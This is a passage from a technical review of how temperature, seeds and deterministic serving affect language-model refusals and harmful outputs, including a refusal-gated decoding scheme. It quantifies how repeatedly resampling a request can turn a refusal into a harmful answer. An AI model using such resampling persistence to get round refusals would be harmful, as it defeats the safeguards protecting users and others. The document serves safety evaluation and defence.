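Under greedy decoding ($T=0$), the seed should make no difference, so no request should flip. Some still do, partly because rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Llama produced exactly the same text all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%.

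The other cause is the judge, which ran at $T=1$. Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times for 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, its noise would explain about 51 of that model's 81 flips at $T=0$. The increase in flip rates with temperature is more trustworthy than the flip rates themselves, because the judge almost never gave mixed labels to identical answers from Llama, and that model's flip rate still rose from 5.1% to 23.6%.

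Different judges also disagree. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same label for 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Over all 20 attempts, 26.8% of requests to these two models flipped at least once. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, 17.5% of requests flipped.

More flips do not necessarily mean more harm, because many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped at least once in the 20 attempts, but only 11.4% did so when partial compliance counted as refusal. Full compliance was least common at $T=1$, at 3.0% of answers, compared with an average of about 6% over all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that answers at $T=1$ may be less coherent and so fail to help the user.

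The inconsistency was also concentrated in requests whose harm is open to dispute. An exploratory analysis sorted requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Much of the inconsistency that a low temperature removes therefore concerns requests that a designer who weights harm by severity might not count as high-risk.

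Larsen also estimates how many attempts a persistent user would need to get a full answer. For requests that a model fully answered at least once, the median is two attempts, but only 13% of model-request pairs meet that condition. The estimate also pools all four temperatures, so it doesn't show how much protection a low temperature would provide.

### How often answers are harmful

The evidence for low temperatures appears stronger for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their answer. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models and concluded that safety degrades as temperature rises. For R1-7B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the share of prompts for which all five answers were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing the top-p or top-k setting made little difference. The researchers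 judged safety with Llama-Guard, a classifier that matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

Because this measure requires all five answers to be safe, randomness can lower the score even when the average answer is no more harmful. If a model gives the same answer every time, all five answers are safe whenever one is. But if each answer has an independent 80% chance of being safe, all five are safe only 33% of the time.

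Other results for R1-7B suggest that this accounts for much of the fall. On StrongReject, a set of requests that violate usage policies, 36.4% of its greedy answers were safe, compared with 35.3% of its answers at $T=0.6$. But all five answers at $T=0.6$ were safe for only 15.0% of prompts.

Jiang and colleagues tested all 12 models on two sets of prompts, using both greedy decoding and the developers' default sampling settings. In 16 of the 24 cases, answers were safer on average with sampling. The full-size R1 model, for example, gave safe answers to 84.7% of StrongReject prompts under greedy decoding and 93.7% at $T=1$. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference, because they used the full prompt sets for greedy decoding and smaller subsets for sampling. The comparison therefore cannot show that sampling makes reasoning models safer, but it also doesn't suggest that greedy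 decoding makes them safer.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied models whose safety training had been weakened by further training on harmless data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on one of two general instruction-and-answer datasets, and repeated each run with five seeds. They gave the models the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench at $T=0$ and $T=0.7$. A separate model, trained on human labels, judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

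The Llama-based models fulfilled more requests on average at $T=0.7$ in every configuration, but the ranges across the five seeds overlapped. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. After four passes through one of the collections, five versions of the Llama model that differed only in training seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests at $T=0.7$. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher who had trained only one version might have reached a different conclusion about temperature.

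Their sampling at $T=0.7$ also used min-p truncation with $\beta=0.1$, which removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Harmful text that begins with such a token could not appear in this test, so the results may understate the effect of temperature without truncation.

### Why the effect differs between prompts

An average harm rate combines prompts on which greedy decoding reduces harm with prompts on which it increases it. To separate them, a researcher needs the probability of harm for each prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calculates bounds on this probability without drawing samples.

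The program keeps a list of partial responses and their probabilities. At each step it takes the most probable one and runs the model once to get the probability of every next token. When a response is complete, an automatic checker decides whether it is harmful. If the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 0.58 and the harmful ones 0.09, the probability of a safe response must be between 0.58 and 0.91. Further steps narrow this range.

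Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a harmful response exceeds 10%, safe if it does not, and open if the bounds are too loose to tell. They compared decoder settings on one model, Qwen3-4B, using two tasks with 300 prompts each. In the toxicity task, the model had to finish a sentence, and a toxicity classifier checked the response. In the code task, it had to continue a program from just before a line known to be insecure, and a rule-based detector checked the response. Both tasks used instructions designed to push the model towards harm, and responses were at most 32 tokens long.

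| Setting | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| $T=1$ | 52 / 144 / 104 | 103 / 53 / 144 |
| $T=0.75$ | 45 / 170 / 85 | 102 / 100 / 98 |
| $T=0.5$ | 44 / 203 / 53 | 98 / 148 / 54 |
| Greedy | 31 / 269 / 0 | 85 / 215 / 0 |

The number of risky toxicity prompts falls from 52 at $T=1$ to 31 under greedy decoding, but "risky" describes different levels of harm in the two rows. At $T=1$, a risky prompt might produce toxic text 11% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the model has only one response to each prompt, so the 31 risky prompts produce toxic text every time.

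The average probability of harm is a better comparison. Under greedy decoding it is 31 out of 300, or 10.3%. At $T=1$ it is between 9% and 32%, based on the bounds from the main experiment. Greedy decoding therefore reduced average toxicity if more than about 5% of the unresolved probability at $T=1$ was toxic. About 12% of the resolved probability was toxic, so a reduction is likely, but its size is unknown.

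The paper also reports that 126 toxicity prompts changed category between $T=1$ and greedy decoding. The 104 open prompts account for most of these changes, since none stayed open. Only one breakdown of the other 22 fits the totals in the table:

- 22 of the 52 risky prompts became safe.
- The other 30 risky prompts now produced toxic text every time.
- One of the 104 open prompts became risky, and the other 103 became safe.
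- All 144 safe prompts stayed safe.

The code task has the same pattern. Of the 103 prompts that were risky at $T=1$, greedy decoding made 19 safe and made 84 produce insecure code every time. The two-output model in the previous section predicts this split. The split also shows how a gate could backfire, since greedy decoding made harm certain on 58% of the risky prompts in the toxicity task and 82% in the code task.

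Temperature makes little difference when one outcome is almost certain. In the two-output model, a small change around $T=1$ has the largest effect when the probability of harm is about 18% or 82%, and hardly any when it is close to 0% or 100%. A third task from Wadhwa and colleagues illustrates this. They asked models to supply email addresses from a leaked company archive, and no decoder setting changed the category of more than six of the 300 prompts. At $T=1$, Qwen3-4B was risky on 153 prompts, and the bounds imply that it leaked an address on those prompts at least 85% of the time on average.

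The same reasoning suggests that the toxicity result would not hold for every model. Under the same instructions at $T=1$, Llama-3.3-70B produced toxic text with an average probability of at least 76%, and Gemma-3-12B with at least 68%. Greedy decoding would more likely increase toxicity in these models than reduce it, although Wadhwa and colleagues did not test this.

In reasoning models, the probability of harm can also depend on which chain of thought the model writes. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, and calculated bounds for the answer that followed each chain. Seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Lowering the temperature only for the final answer would not remove this variation.

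### What one greedy answer per prompt misses

Many safety tests collect one greedy answer per prompt. As the previous section explained, such a test can miss harm in a model that will sample. Joshi and colleagues propose a "deterministic illusion index" to measure how much it misses. Let $R_{\text{greedy}}$ be the share of prompts with a harmful greedy answer, and $R_k$ the share with at least one harmful answer in $k$ samples. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

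$$I(k) = \frac{R_k - R_{\text{greedy}}}{R_k}$$

It is zero when the two tests find the same risk and approaches one when the greedy test finds almost none of it. Joshi and colleagues also give a bound for individual prompts, using the earlier formula for repeated requests. If the greedy answer is safe but each sample has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of being harmful, the greedy test underestimates the risk of $k$ samples by at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 16 samples, that is about 15 percentage points. The bound holds for any model with independent samples. The paper's results for eight samples are meant to show how often real models meet its conditions.

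| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hide more of their risk. In the last five rows, however, the gap between the two tests barely changes. The index rises because the total risk falls, so a similar gap is a larger fraction of the total. DeepSeek-R1-Distill has the worst index in the table and the lowest risk on both tests.

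The index also combines the effect of randomness with the effect of more attempts. When sampled eight times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 32% of prompts. If all prompts were equally risky, that would mean a 4.7% chance of harm per sample, lower than the 6% for greedy decoding. The true chance could be much higher, so the table doesn't show whether one random answer is more dangerous than one greedy answer.

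There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. Joshi and colleagues attribute them to "our simulations" in the caption of the results table, and their description of these safety tests does not include the number of prompts or name the judge. They describe DeepSeek-R1-Distill as having high risk even under greedy decoding in one place and as an example of excellent greedy safety in another.

The 3% greedy failure rate for that model is also hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' results. They tested six distilled R1 models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1, and with greedy decoding each gave unsafe responses to about 45% or more of StrongReject prompts. They used different prompts, and their judge read the chain of thought as well as the answer, but the discrepancy is large enough to make the table weak evidence.

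The experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier better supports the underlying concern. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to most of the requests it had handled safely under greedy decoding. The experiment used far more samples than a typical user would request, but it confirms that a greedy test can miss nearly all the prompts that can produce harmful answers.

A developer who plans to use sampling must therefore test with it, and Larsen estimates how many samples are needed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy answer had the same label as the majority of five greedy answers 98.7% of the time. At $T=1$, the agreement was 90.3% for one answer and 94.8% for the majority of three. But a majority is a poor standard for severe harm. If a model refuses four times and gives dangerous instructions the fifth, the majority label is still "refusal". Three samples may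 be enough to estimate a model's usual behaviour, but they will often miss a rare failure.

Calculating bounds avoids this problem, but the program from Wadhwa and colleagues needs access to the model's token probabilities and took about two minutes per toxicity or code prompt, even with the 32-token limit. It must explore more partial responses as the output's length and entropy increase, which makes the method impractical for long answers at high temperature.

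Testing is harder still if the temperature depends on risk. A developer needs to test harmful prompts both with greedy decoding, which the system is supposed to use on them, and at the higher temperature intended for low-risk contexts. The risk assessor will sometimes misclassify a harmful prompt as harmless, and the model will then answer at the higher temperature. Tests at that temperature need enough samples to catch rare failures.

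## How close to deterministic can a deployed model get?

A developer who controls the server can make some models return exactly the same text every time they receive the same prompt, usually with some loss of speed. On an ordinary server, the wording of long answers often varies even with greedy decoding, and occasionally the substance does too. Even a perfectly repeatable model can change its answer when a user rewords the question.

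Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, a system for making servers repeatable, treat an answer as a function of everything that can affect it. Slightly simplified, their formula is

$$y = F(x, s, D, B)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is the random seed, $D$ is the deployment (the model, its software and its hardware) and $B$ is the state of the server at that moment, including other users' requests. Greedy decoding removes the dependence on $s$. A repeatable server must also remove the dependence on $B$, so that $F(x,s,D,B) = F(x,s,D,B')$ for any two states.

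### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A language model computes its scores from very long sums, which a graphics processor splits among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that generating text normally involves no operation that adds the cores' results in the order they finish, and so rejects this common explanation for the variation in a model's output. Repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results every time.

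The order changes because a server processes users' requests in batches and splits the sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The server may also divide a single request differently from one run to the next, for example when it reuses stored work from an earlier prompt that began with the same words.

These rounding differences are tiny, but Joshi and colleagues show how they can change a text. A model is completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". It gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so the gap between their scores is

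$$\ln\frac{0.500}{0.499} \approx 0.002$$

If a different order of addition shifts this gap by 0.004, the two probabilities swap. Greedy decoding then picks "butter", and the rest of the recipe may change. A shift of that size is easy to produce because in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

Greedy decoding magnifies rounding error. At $T=1$, the swap changes the chance of "eggs" from 50.0% to 49.9%, but under greedy decoding it changes the chance from 100% to 0%. Rounding therefore matters when the top options are nearly tied. Rounding is very unlikely to close the gap of 3 in the earlier refusal example, but if "refuse" and "comply" are nearly level, the load on the server can determine which one a user gets. This is one reason Larsen found requests that flipped at $T=0$.

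A long answer has many points where two tokens can be nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at $T=0$, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but an early difference in wording can change the rest of the answer.

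### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Ordinary software might split 1,000 stored items into four groups of 250 to keep the processor busy, then split them differently when the load changes. The rewritten version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 items in the last group. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

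The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials of one test produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34%, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In late 2026 these modes are still optional. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its mode as disabled by default.

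These modes also don't work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that each mode produced when they changed the batch, divided the prompt differently or reused stored work. This is stricter than comparing texts, since small score changes often don't change the chosen token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched in every comparison for both vLLM configurations and one of the two SGLang configurations. For the other SGLang configuration, they matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating text token by token and processing the same text in one go.

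On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category. vLLM matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons with one of these configurations, compared with 70 in its normal mode. vLLM's list of validated models includes the Llama 3.1 series but no Gemma 3 model, so a developer would benefit from checking that list and then testing the exact configuration. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, with a formal proof that it is deterministic under stated assumptions. The server passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

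Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. On servers with four graphics processors, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the slowed server could process them. Their system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long when they tuned it to the expected traffic. It keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few choices that could let the batch affect the result.

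Others report similar reductions in overhead from controlling the batch itself. *BlockLock* (2026), which fixes the batch's shape, increased response times by 5.4% to 6.9%, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled them. *CoRun* (2026) achieved 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant methods. The developers tested their own systems, so the exact reductions are uncertain, but the results make it unlikely that deterministic serving has to take twice as long.

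### Can a server make only risky requests repeatable?

The general scheme needs repeatable answers only in risky contexts, so producing them everywhere seems wasteful. Batch invariance is hard to apply selectively because requests in a batch share the same kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one deterministic request forced the whole batch onto the slower batch-invariant kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Its method instead generates text with the fast kernels, repeats the calculation in a fixed order for the selected requests, and goes back to correct any token that differs.

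Selecting requests in this way may not be worthwhile if making every request deterministic comes to add little overhead. Xin and colleagues adapted *LLM-42* to their own test server and made 2% of requests deterministic. Typical response times were 15% to 20% longer than with their own system, which made every request deterministic. *LLM-42* had slightly higher throughput than their system on a batch of long documents when at most 20% of requests were deterministic. The comparison is suggestive at best because Xin and colleagues built the competing system.

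Low-risk requests can be repeatable too, even at a high temperature. SGLang's deterministic mode adds a random number $g_i$ to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

If the $g_i$ are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. SGLang computes the $g_i$ from the seed, so answers still vary across seeds but are always the same for a given prompt and seed.

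Repeatability therefore doesn't require greedy decoding, and it doesn't protect against harm in the way greedy decoding can. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts at $T=1$. With one fixed seed, each prompt gets the same random draws every time, so about 50 prompts will always produce a harmful answer and the rest never will. Greedy decoding would avoid harm on all 1,000 if the most likely token at each step leads to the safe answer.

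Combining the two methods on one server causes another problem. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p truncation, and a gate would create such mixed batches. Their own system avoids this by accepting only seeded sampling when that option is on. A server could perhaps do the same and give risky prompts a temperature very close to zero instead of switching to greedy decoding.

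### Identical text, stable odds and stable meaning

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals that people often call determinism:

- **Bitwise determinism** means that the same prompt always yields exactly the same text.
- **Distributional reproducibility** means that individual answers may vary but each kind of answer keeps the same probability.
- **Semantic stability** means that the meaning or the outcome of the task stays the same, even if the wording changes.

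They argue that developers should aim for stable probabilities and stable meaning by default, and require identical text only for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

In practice, a model's wording changes much more often than its answers. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under greedy decoding at three levels of server load. On an ordinary SGLang server, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16. Each model's overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so an average score would have hidden the changed answers. A 2.5% rate of changed answers may be tolerable for homework but not for drug doses.

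A safety-critical use mainly needs stable meaning, because harm depends on what an answer leads people or software to do. The meaning must also be correct, since a model can consistently recommend a fatal dose. Any system that samples needs at least stable probabilities, because otherwise a failure rate measured before release may not hold afterwards. Identical text is the narrowest of the three goals, but it is the one engineers can enable and verify. It guarantees the same meaning for the same prompt and lets investigators reproduce a failure.

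That guarantee holds only while the deployment $D$ stays the same. Xin and colleagues get matching outputs only when the model, deployment and tuned values stay fixed, and changing the number of processors can alter the outputs. A company that wants to reproduce a decision a year later must keep the original prompt, model, software and hardware configuration.

### Consistency in finance

Banks have reason to want identical outputs, because auditors may ask them to reproduce a decision months later. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports using retrieved passages, summarising client information in a fixed format, and writing database queries. Each combination of model, task and temperature had 16 runs, for a total of 480. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were identical at $T=0$.

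| Model | Questions on reports | Summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Medium | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The evidence doesn't support Khatchadourian and Franco's general conclusion that large models are inherently less repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by changing the server's kernels, and vLLM now lists GPT-OSS-120B among its validated models. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, but small models aren't reliably repeatable either. Although Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% in their tests, its greedy answers usually varied in Larsen's experiment. The two experiments used different prompts and servers, which evidently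 matter more than the model's size.

The results warrant caution for other reasons too. With 16 runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two top-scoring models. They note that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

At $T=0.2$, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries every time. On questions about the annual reports, however, consistency fell to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Granite, both from 100%. The small increase in temperature had a larger effect on the task that allowed many wordings, so a designer setting temperature by risk would need to measure consistency for each task.

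### Consistency in military and medical use

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured differences in meaning in language models' military advice in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model had to recommend a course of action to the president in its own words. They ran 20 simulations per model, with 20 responses in each at $T=1$.

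They used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare all 190 pairs of responses in a simulation. Their inconsistency score is one minus the average similarity, so identical texts score zero. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

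All five models' recommendations varied more than a change of wording would explain, and some pairs had almost nothing in common. GPT-4 was the least consistent. The models became more consistent when the scenario continued with an accidental attack that caused casualties, but that prompt also included an earlier recommendation, which may have narrowed the options.

The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could cause more inconsistency than sampling at $T=1$ had. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words could therefore get conflicting advice, even if the model gives each of them the same answer every time. These models are now old, and the score measures disagreement rather than harm, since two different plans can both be sensible. Still, the result is direct evidence that a low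 temperature doesn't keep the meaning of a model's answers stable when the prompt is reworded.

The evidence from medicine is thinner. Shrivastava and colleagues cite work by Grabb and colleagues (2024) on automated mental-health care, which found that models were inconsistent in the safety of their responses to users. Consistent safety is closer to what a designer cares about than identical wording, but the finding doesn't show how much of the inconsistency a lower temperature would remove.

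### Who controls the settings

Whoever runs the server can set the temperature, choose the kernels and decide when to update the model. A hospital or bank that hosts an open model can therefore apply the whole scheme. A customer who uses a model through a provider's interface has only the controls the provider offers. Khatchadourian and Franco requested greedy decoding and a fixed seed for GPT-OSS-120B on IBM's hosted service, but the outputs still varied.

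According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" outputs for repeated requests in its 2024 documentation. It offered a seed setting and a fingerprint that helped customers notice when the underlying system had changed. The five commercial models in the military study accepted a temperature setting in 2024, with a default of 1, but a provider can restrict or remove that setting in a later model. Only the provider could then set the temperature by risk, so an application developer would have to send risky prompts to a different model or rely on checks outside the decoder.

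## Can a model keep its refusals fixed while sampling everything else freely?

A server can keep nearly all of a model's greedy refusals fixed while sampling other answers at a high temperature, and this adds only 2% to 4% to the typical response time. Howard and colleagues showed this with refusal-gated decoding, the closest test of the general scheme at the level of whole prompts. The server uses the model's own greedy answer to assess risk. If that answer is a refusal, the user receives it, and otherwise the server samples. A prompt therefore counts as risky only if the model would already decline it, which limits how much harm the method can prevent.

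### How the gate works

The simplest gate would generate a complete greedy answer to every prompt and discard it unless it was a refusal, which nearly doubles the response time for prompts that the model answers. Refusal-gated decoding stops the greedy answer much sooner because most refusals begin with a stock phrase. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

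The method has four steps:

1. The server processes the prompt and starts to write a greedy answer.
2. After each token, it compares the text with a list of refusal openings. The text is compatible with the list if it could still grow into one of the openings or if it already begins with one.
3. As soon as the text becomes incompatible, the server discards it and draws a new answer to the original prompt at the high temperature.
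4. If the text stays compatible to the end, the server returns it as the answer.

For example, "I" is compatible because it could become "I cannot". If the next word is "think", the text no longer matches any opening and the server switches to sampling. If the text reaches "I cannot", it has matched a complete opening, so the server finishes the refusal and returns it. On prompts that the models answered, the check took between 1.4 and 3.1 tokens on average, depending on the model. The server reuses its stored calculations for the prompt when it starts again.

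The list combines openings from JailbreakBench's refusal detector, a few the researchers wrote by hand, and some they learned separately for each model. To learn these, they had each model answer harmful and harmless practice prompts and used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to label the answers. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, this step added only two openings.

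### Why other answers keep their usual probabilities

Let $g(x)$ be the greedy answer to prompt $x$, and let $R(x)=1$ if the gate returns it as a refusal. Write $S_T(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ under ordinary sampling at temperature $T$, including any truncation. The probability that the user receives $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(x)=1 \text{ and } y = g(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } R(x)=1 \text{ and } y \ne g(x) \\ S_T(y \mid x) & \text{if } R(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

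The last line is exact because $R(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so the gate cannot make some random draws more likely than others, and because the server discards the trial tokens, so they cannot influence the new answer.

Suppose the greedy response to a prompt is an answer, but ordinary sampling produces a refusal 20% of the time. The gate doesn't change that rate. A gate that checked the sampled response and resampled every refusal would reduce it to zero. If the server kept the greedy tokens and sampled only the rest, every answer would start with the same words.

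In the earlier two-output model, the gate uses greedy decoding only where it reduces harm, because the greedy answer is a refusal only when the score gap $d$ is positive. In the mixture where 10% of the risky prompts had $d=-1$, the best single temperature brought the harm rate down to about 9%. With the gate, the rate at $T=1$ is

$$0.1 \times 0.731 \approx 7.3\%$$

since all the remaining harm comes from prompts on which the model prefers the harmful output. This calculation assumes that the gate recognises every refusal and that refusing is the only safe response.

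### Predicting a refusal from the model's activations

Howard and colleagues also built a faster variant that tries to predict the refusal before the model writes anything. A small classifier reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, taken from one chosen layer, and estimates the probability that the greedy answer will be a refusal:

$$s(x) = \sigma\left(w^\top h(x) + b\right)$$

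Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The server compares $s(x)$ with two thresholds. If $s(x)$ is above the upper threshold, the server returns the greedy answer, even if the text check would have missed the refusal. If $s(x)$ is below the lower threshold, it samples immediately. Otherwise, it runs the usual text check.

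The researchers set the thresholds on practice prompts. For the upper threshold, they chose the lowest value at which at least 98% of the extra prompts it caught were real refusals. For the lower threshold, they allowed no more than 0.5% of refusals to skip the text check. They used no upper threshold for Llama-3.1-8B, so on that model the classifier could only save time.

This variant added at most 0.5% to the typical response time and kept about as many refusals as the text check alone. For six of the seven models, the timing leaves out the classifier, but this hardly matters because an earlier version of the paper measured the classifier at 37 microseconds per prompt, compared with about 24 milliseconds for one greedy token.

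### Refusals at ordinary and high temperatures

The main experiment used three Qwen models, three Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters. The 2,650 prompts came from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, three test sets that contain both harmful and harmless requests. According to their labels, a model should refuse 1,300 of the prompts and answer the other 1,350. The researchers sampled each prompt ten times at each of the temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2, with at most 128 tokens per answer.

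Each model had a fixed truncation rule, so these temperatures are milder than they sound. Llama's rule, from *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025), was designed to work without a parameter that developers must tune.

Three classifiers labeled every answer, and the majority decided the label. They first identified 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding across the seven models. The next table gives the percentage of these cases that still produced a coherent refusal when the server sampled one answer, averaged over the three test sets.

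| Model | $T=1$, sampling | $T=1$, gate | $T=2$, sampling | $T=2$, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4 | 98.6 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9 | 98.3 | 86.7 | 98.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2 | 97.8 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 99.5 |
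| Average | 96.8 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 98.3 |

At $T=2$, the gate raises the average by 6.4 percentage points. It kept more refusals than ordinary sampling in 207 of the 210 comparisons at that temperature and tied in the other three, with one comparison for each combination of model, test set and random seed. However, few applications use such a high temperature, and at $T=1$ the gain is only 1.8 points.

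The gate makes a larger difference when a user asks repeatedly. This table covers prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, and shows the percentage for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer rather than a refusal.

| Model | $T=1$, sampling | $T=1$, gate | $T=2$, sampling | $T=2$, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 9.6 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 4.3 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
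| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 6.1 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 4.0 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 4.8 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 1.5 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

Even at $T=1$, the gate reduces this rate by 44% to 82%, depending on the model. At ordinary temperatures, the gate is therefore most useful in a service where users can easily resend a request, although, like any deterministic decoding, it doesn't stop them from rewording it.

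Some of the refusals lost at high temperature were replaced by incoherent text. For Qwen3.8-27B at $T=2$, about 7% of the samples on WildJailbreak were incoherent. That share is probably larger at $T=3$, which the earlier version of the paper tested with WildGuard as the only judge. On JailbreakBench at that temperature, ordinary sampling kept 29% of Llama's greedy refusals, and the gate kept 99%.

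High temperatures also change how a model words its refusals. On harmful prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's samples that began with a listed refusal opening fell from 72.5% at $T=1$ to 47.3% at $T=2$. Coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, so most of the change was from stock refusals to less familiar ones. A gate that checked the sampled text against its list would miss many of these. Checking the greedy answer works better because its wording is more predictable.

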